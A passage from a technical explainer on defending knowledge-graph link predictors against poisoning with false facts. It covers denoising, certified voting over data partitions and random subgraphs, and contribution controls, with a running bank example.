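Some attackers already choose facts to avoid detection. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the 2021 attack by Banerjee and others is meant to lower the risk of exposure rather than increase the damage. MaSS, the 2023 attack that inserts indicative paths, is designed to keep its false facts meaningful. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* adds that MaSS also preserves the model's performance on clean facts, so a bank that monitored only its predictor's overall accuracy wouldn't notice the attack.

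Inserting facts that look ordinary should weaken the attack. A fact to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 has half the initial effect of one it firmly rejects, even without any weighting. The loss was more visible in the indirect attack of 2019, which kept its false facts away from the target. On WN18 it did less damage than the direct attack, despite making over three times as many insertions.

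Plausible facts can still do a lot of harm. Guo (2026) reports in *The Deterministic Horizon* that MaSS succeeded in 92.3% of attacks on an undefended TransE model. This success rate isn't comparable with a fall in MRR, but it is a good reason not to rely on false facts being implausible.

### Making the training less sensitive

In image recognition, adversarial training means training a model on altered images with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Adversarial training is harder against poisoning because the attacker changes the training data itself. A defender would have to find the most damaging insertion for the current model, estimate how retraining with it would change the model, adjust the model to reduce that effect, and repeat. Influence scores could estimate the effect without retraining, but the defender would still have to search millions of possible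 facts.

Knowledge-graph researchers have used adversarial methods since 2017, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that these methods aim to make predictions more accurate, and that their adversarial examples are not facts an attacker could add to the graph.

Song and colleagues' denoising method has the same limitation. It adds random noise to an entity's vector during training and computes the direction in which the fact's score rises fastest. An extra loss term trains the model so that this direction points back towards the clean vector. They tested it on FB15k-237 with TuckER, a model that multiplies vectors together through a learned table of weights. With heavy noise on the entity vectors, denoising raised TuckER's MRR from 0.141 to 0.286. On clean data, the improvement was only about 0.4%.

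They also calculate a certificate, which is a guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the vectors can alter the answer. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ 1,000 times and find a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the model still gives the right answer. The guaranteed distance is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If $p$ is 0.84, the distance is about one standard deviation. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, there is no guarantee.

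In the first DistMult example, moving Karl's vector by 0.32 is enough for Alice to tie with Joe, so no valid certificate for that ranking could exceed 0.32. Karl's insertion moved the vector by 0.5. The bank can't predict how far an inserted fact will move a vector, and retraining moves the other vectors too. A certificate against noise therefore can't be converted into a number of false facts that the model can withstand.

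Denoising also improved the certificates much less than it improved accuracy under noise. The share of test facts with a certified correct answer stayed at 25.3% for TuckER and rose from 26.3% to 26.6% for HousE, the other model Song and colleagues trained this way. They didn't test any poisoning attacks.

A bank could also average the predictions of several models trained on the whole graph. On FB15k-237, such an ensemble might stabilise the first-place rankings that change when a single model is retrained. But every model would learn the same inserted fact. The symmetry attack and the rule-based attack damaged DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by similar amounts on WN18RR, so combining those three would offer little protection against either.

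### Splitting the facts and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to stop an inserted example from reaching every model. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Their experiments used images, but the argument applies just as well to facts:

1. Run each fact through a fixed hash function, which turns it into a number, and use that number to assign it to one of 50 parts. The assignment must depend only on the fact itself.
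2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the facts in a fixed order.
3. Ask all 50 models for their top answer and return the one with the most votes.

An inserted fact goes into only one part of the training data, so it can change only one model. The other 49 are identical to before because they train on the same data in the same order with the same seed. In the worst case, the changed model switches its vote from the right answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes.

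Suppose Joe gets 30 votes, Alice gets 12 and other people share the remaining 8. After eight insertions, Joe still leads by at least 22 to 20. A ninth could produce a tie at 21. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the rival, the number of insertions that can't change the answer is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. The result here is 8 or 9. The guarantee also covers deletions, and replacing one fact with another counts as two changes.

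This guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within the limit, including one who knows the hash function and has copies of all the models. Such an attacker could write nine facts that land in nine different parts, but the calculation already allows for that. The proof is stronger than a test against an informed attacker, because the test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of.

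If the method were used on a knowledge graph and all 50 models drew their synthetic negatives from one shared list of entities, an inserted fact that created a new entity would change every model at once. The owner would have to fix the list separately. The proof also covers only the winning answer, so if investigators read a list of ten names, an attacker might still change the order of the others.

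Accuracy suffers because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi's results for two image datasets show how quickly this can happen:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes at which half the test images remain certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
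| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The traffic signs are the closest parallel to a sparse graph. There are 43 kinds of sign and about 39,000 training images, so when the images are split among 50 models, each model trains on about 18 images of an average sign. With 100 models, each trains on about 9, and accuracy drops sharply. The larger ensemble also tolerates fewer changes, because its models agree less often.

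### Would a sparse graph survive the split?

There seems to be no published test of this guarantee on a knowledge graph, but the number of facts per entity gives some idea of what would happen. The table assumes that all the models agree and that the rival wins a tie.

| Models | Insertions tolerated if all models agree | Facts per entity in each part, WN18RR | Facts per entity in each part, FB15k-237 |
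|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.3 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

With 50 models, each model gets too little of WN18RR to predict well. Each part has about 1,740 facts, which can mention at most 3,480 of the graph's 40,559 entities. An entity with four facts can appear in at most four parts, so at least 46 models have no training facts about it. The right answer is therefore extremely unlikely to get 30 votes.

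Many WN18RR predictions also depend on a single stored fact, the target with its subject and object swapped. Only one model would receive that fact, so even a split into three would leave the other two without the main evidence. This isn't really a fault in the voting scheme. Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers deletion as well as insertion, and no method can guarantee that an answer will stay correct after the deletion of the one fact it depends on.

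FB15k-237 probably has enough facts to be split into a few parts. With five parts, each entity would have 7.5 facts on average in each part, about as many as in the whole of WN18, though leaked inverse facts make WN18 unusually easy. A unanimous vote would then withstand two insertions, which is more than the single edit per target in the attribution experiments. But FB15k-237 seems to be the benchmark that needs this guarantee least, because a chosen insertion does little damage there even without a defence.

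*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting the training data and letting models trained on the separate parts vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the models are the most data-efficient available. If the conjecture is right, better protection for sparse graphs will have to come mainly from models that need fewer facts to learn from.

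A second version of Levine and Feizi's defence suggests one way of doing this. All the models share features learned from the unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 89.0%. That version protects only against changed labels, so it wouldn't stop an inserted image. One might apply the idea to a knowledge graph by taking entity vectors from a language model given only the entities' names, then training the rest of each model on its own part of the graph. An attacker who can't create or rename entities couldn't alter the shared vectors.

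### Voting over random subgraphs

A defender can train models on random, overlapping subsets of the graph instead of separate parts, which leaves more facts for each model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes this approach, called bagging, as giving probabilistic guarantees. A variant called hash bagging is meant to protect a whole set of predictions, whereas Levine and Feizi calculate each prediction's tolerance to poisoning separately.

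Guo defends link prediction by training 100 models, each on a random subgraph that keeps each fact with a fixed probability. Each model votes for its top ten entities, and the entity with the most votes wins. On TransE, this lowered the success rate of the MaSS attack from 92.3% to 8.7% (95% confidence interval 7.1% to 10.6%). Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 14.3% of the time.

These are the most encouraging results for any defence against false facts in a link predictor. The guarantee that goes with them is another matter. If $p_A$ is the winner's share of the votes and $q$ is the probability of keeping a fact, Guo's formula for the number of changes that the prediction can withstand is

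$$\left\lfloor\frac{\log p_A-\log(1-p_A)}{2\,|\log(1-q)|}\right\rfloor$$

In Guo's example, the winner has 92% of the votes and each subgraph keeps 70% of the facts. The formula gives 1. But a single inserted fact would appear in about 70 of the 100 subgraphs. In the worst case, all 70 models would change their votes, leaving the original winner with about 28 votes and a rival with as many as 72.

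In this example, the guarantee would cover one insertion only if each subgraph kept less than about 46% of the facts, even with one vote per model. The formula also leaves out Alice's votes, which is a problem when each model has ten votes. Joe could appear in 92 of the top-ten lists and Alice in 91, and changing two lists would then be enough to put Alice ahead.

The measured protection may be real, but the formula doesn't explain it. If 70% of the models have learned a false fact that usually works, the majority should still be wrong. One possible explanation is that MaSS inserts paths made of several facts. A path of two facts would remain intact in only 49% of the subgraphs, and a path of three in 34%. The defence would then break up most of the paths but do much less against a single inserted fact, such as those used in the copying attack. Running that attack against the same 100 subgraphs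 would show whether this explanation is correct.

The defence is also slow. Training 100 models one after another on FB15k-237, at 15 minutes each, would take about a day, or somewhat less because each model trains on fewer facts. A bank with several graphics cards could easily train them overnight.

### Controlling what enters the graph

All the defences described so far start after the false fact is in the training data. The owner can also control who adds facts and review what they add. The 2021 experiments bypassed any such controls, so the following reasoning, based on the attacks' budgets, is untested.

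Limits on new contributors work best against attacks that need many insertions. The fake-user attack on the digital music data used 44 new accounts at its 0.5% level, and a shop could make accounts slow or expensive to open. The copying attack needs to insert only one fact, and no reasonable limit would prevent that.

The bank can raise the number of facts an attacker needs by reading further down the ranking. Each decoy that overtakes Joe normally lowers him by one place, so pushing him from first to eleventh takes ten decoys. Ten new facts linking Karl to people he doesn't work with are much easier to notice than one. This defence can still fail, because a few targets in the symmetry experiments fell by tens of thousands of places.

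Influence scores could help reviewers choose which facts to check. The owner would list the most important predictions, score recent facts by their influence on each, and send those with the most negative scores to a reviewer. Based on the timings in the attribution experiments, scoring the neighbours of 1,000 predictions on FB15k-237 would take about 18 minutes with gradient dot products, or 13 hours with the full influence function. Like the CRIAGE detector, this method might miss a false fact that the model has already learned well, so it would be better to score new facts with a model trained before they arrived.

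A provenance record, which stores who supplied each fact and when, is mostly useful once somebody has found a false fact. The owner can then remove everything else from the same source and retrain. Provenance could also strengthen the voting defence. If the hash function used the contributor's identity instead of the fact, all of one person's facts would go to the same model. In the example with 30 votes against 12, eight dishonest contributors couldn't change the answer, however many facts they added. An attacker could get around this by opening extra accounts, so the owner would still have to limit them. The parts of the training data would also be uneven in size if a few contributors supplied most of the graph.

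Karl's deposit into Alice's account is harder to defend against because it may be genuine. A reviewer would approve it, and the provenance record would correctly show Karl as its source. The bank could instead train one model with the last month's facts and another without them, then investigate any important prediction that differs sharply between the two. This comparison doesn't require the inserted fact to be false.

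This defence should work better on some graphs than on others. In the corrected experiments by Betz and colleagues, retraining on unchanged data hardly moved the multiplicative models' targets on WN18RR, so a sudden fall would stand out. On FB15k-237, retraining alone moved many more of them, which would cause frequent false alarms unless the bank averaged several models on each side of the comparison. If Karl knew that the bank held back a month of facts, he could also avoid detection by making his deposit early and waiting five weeks.
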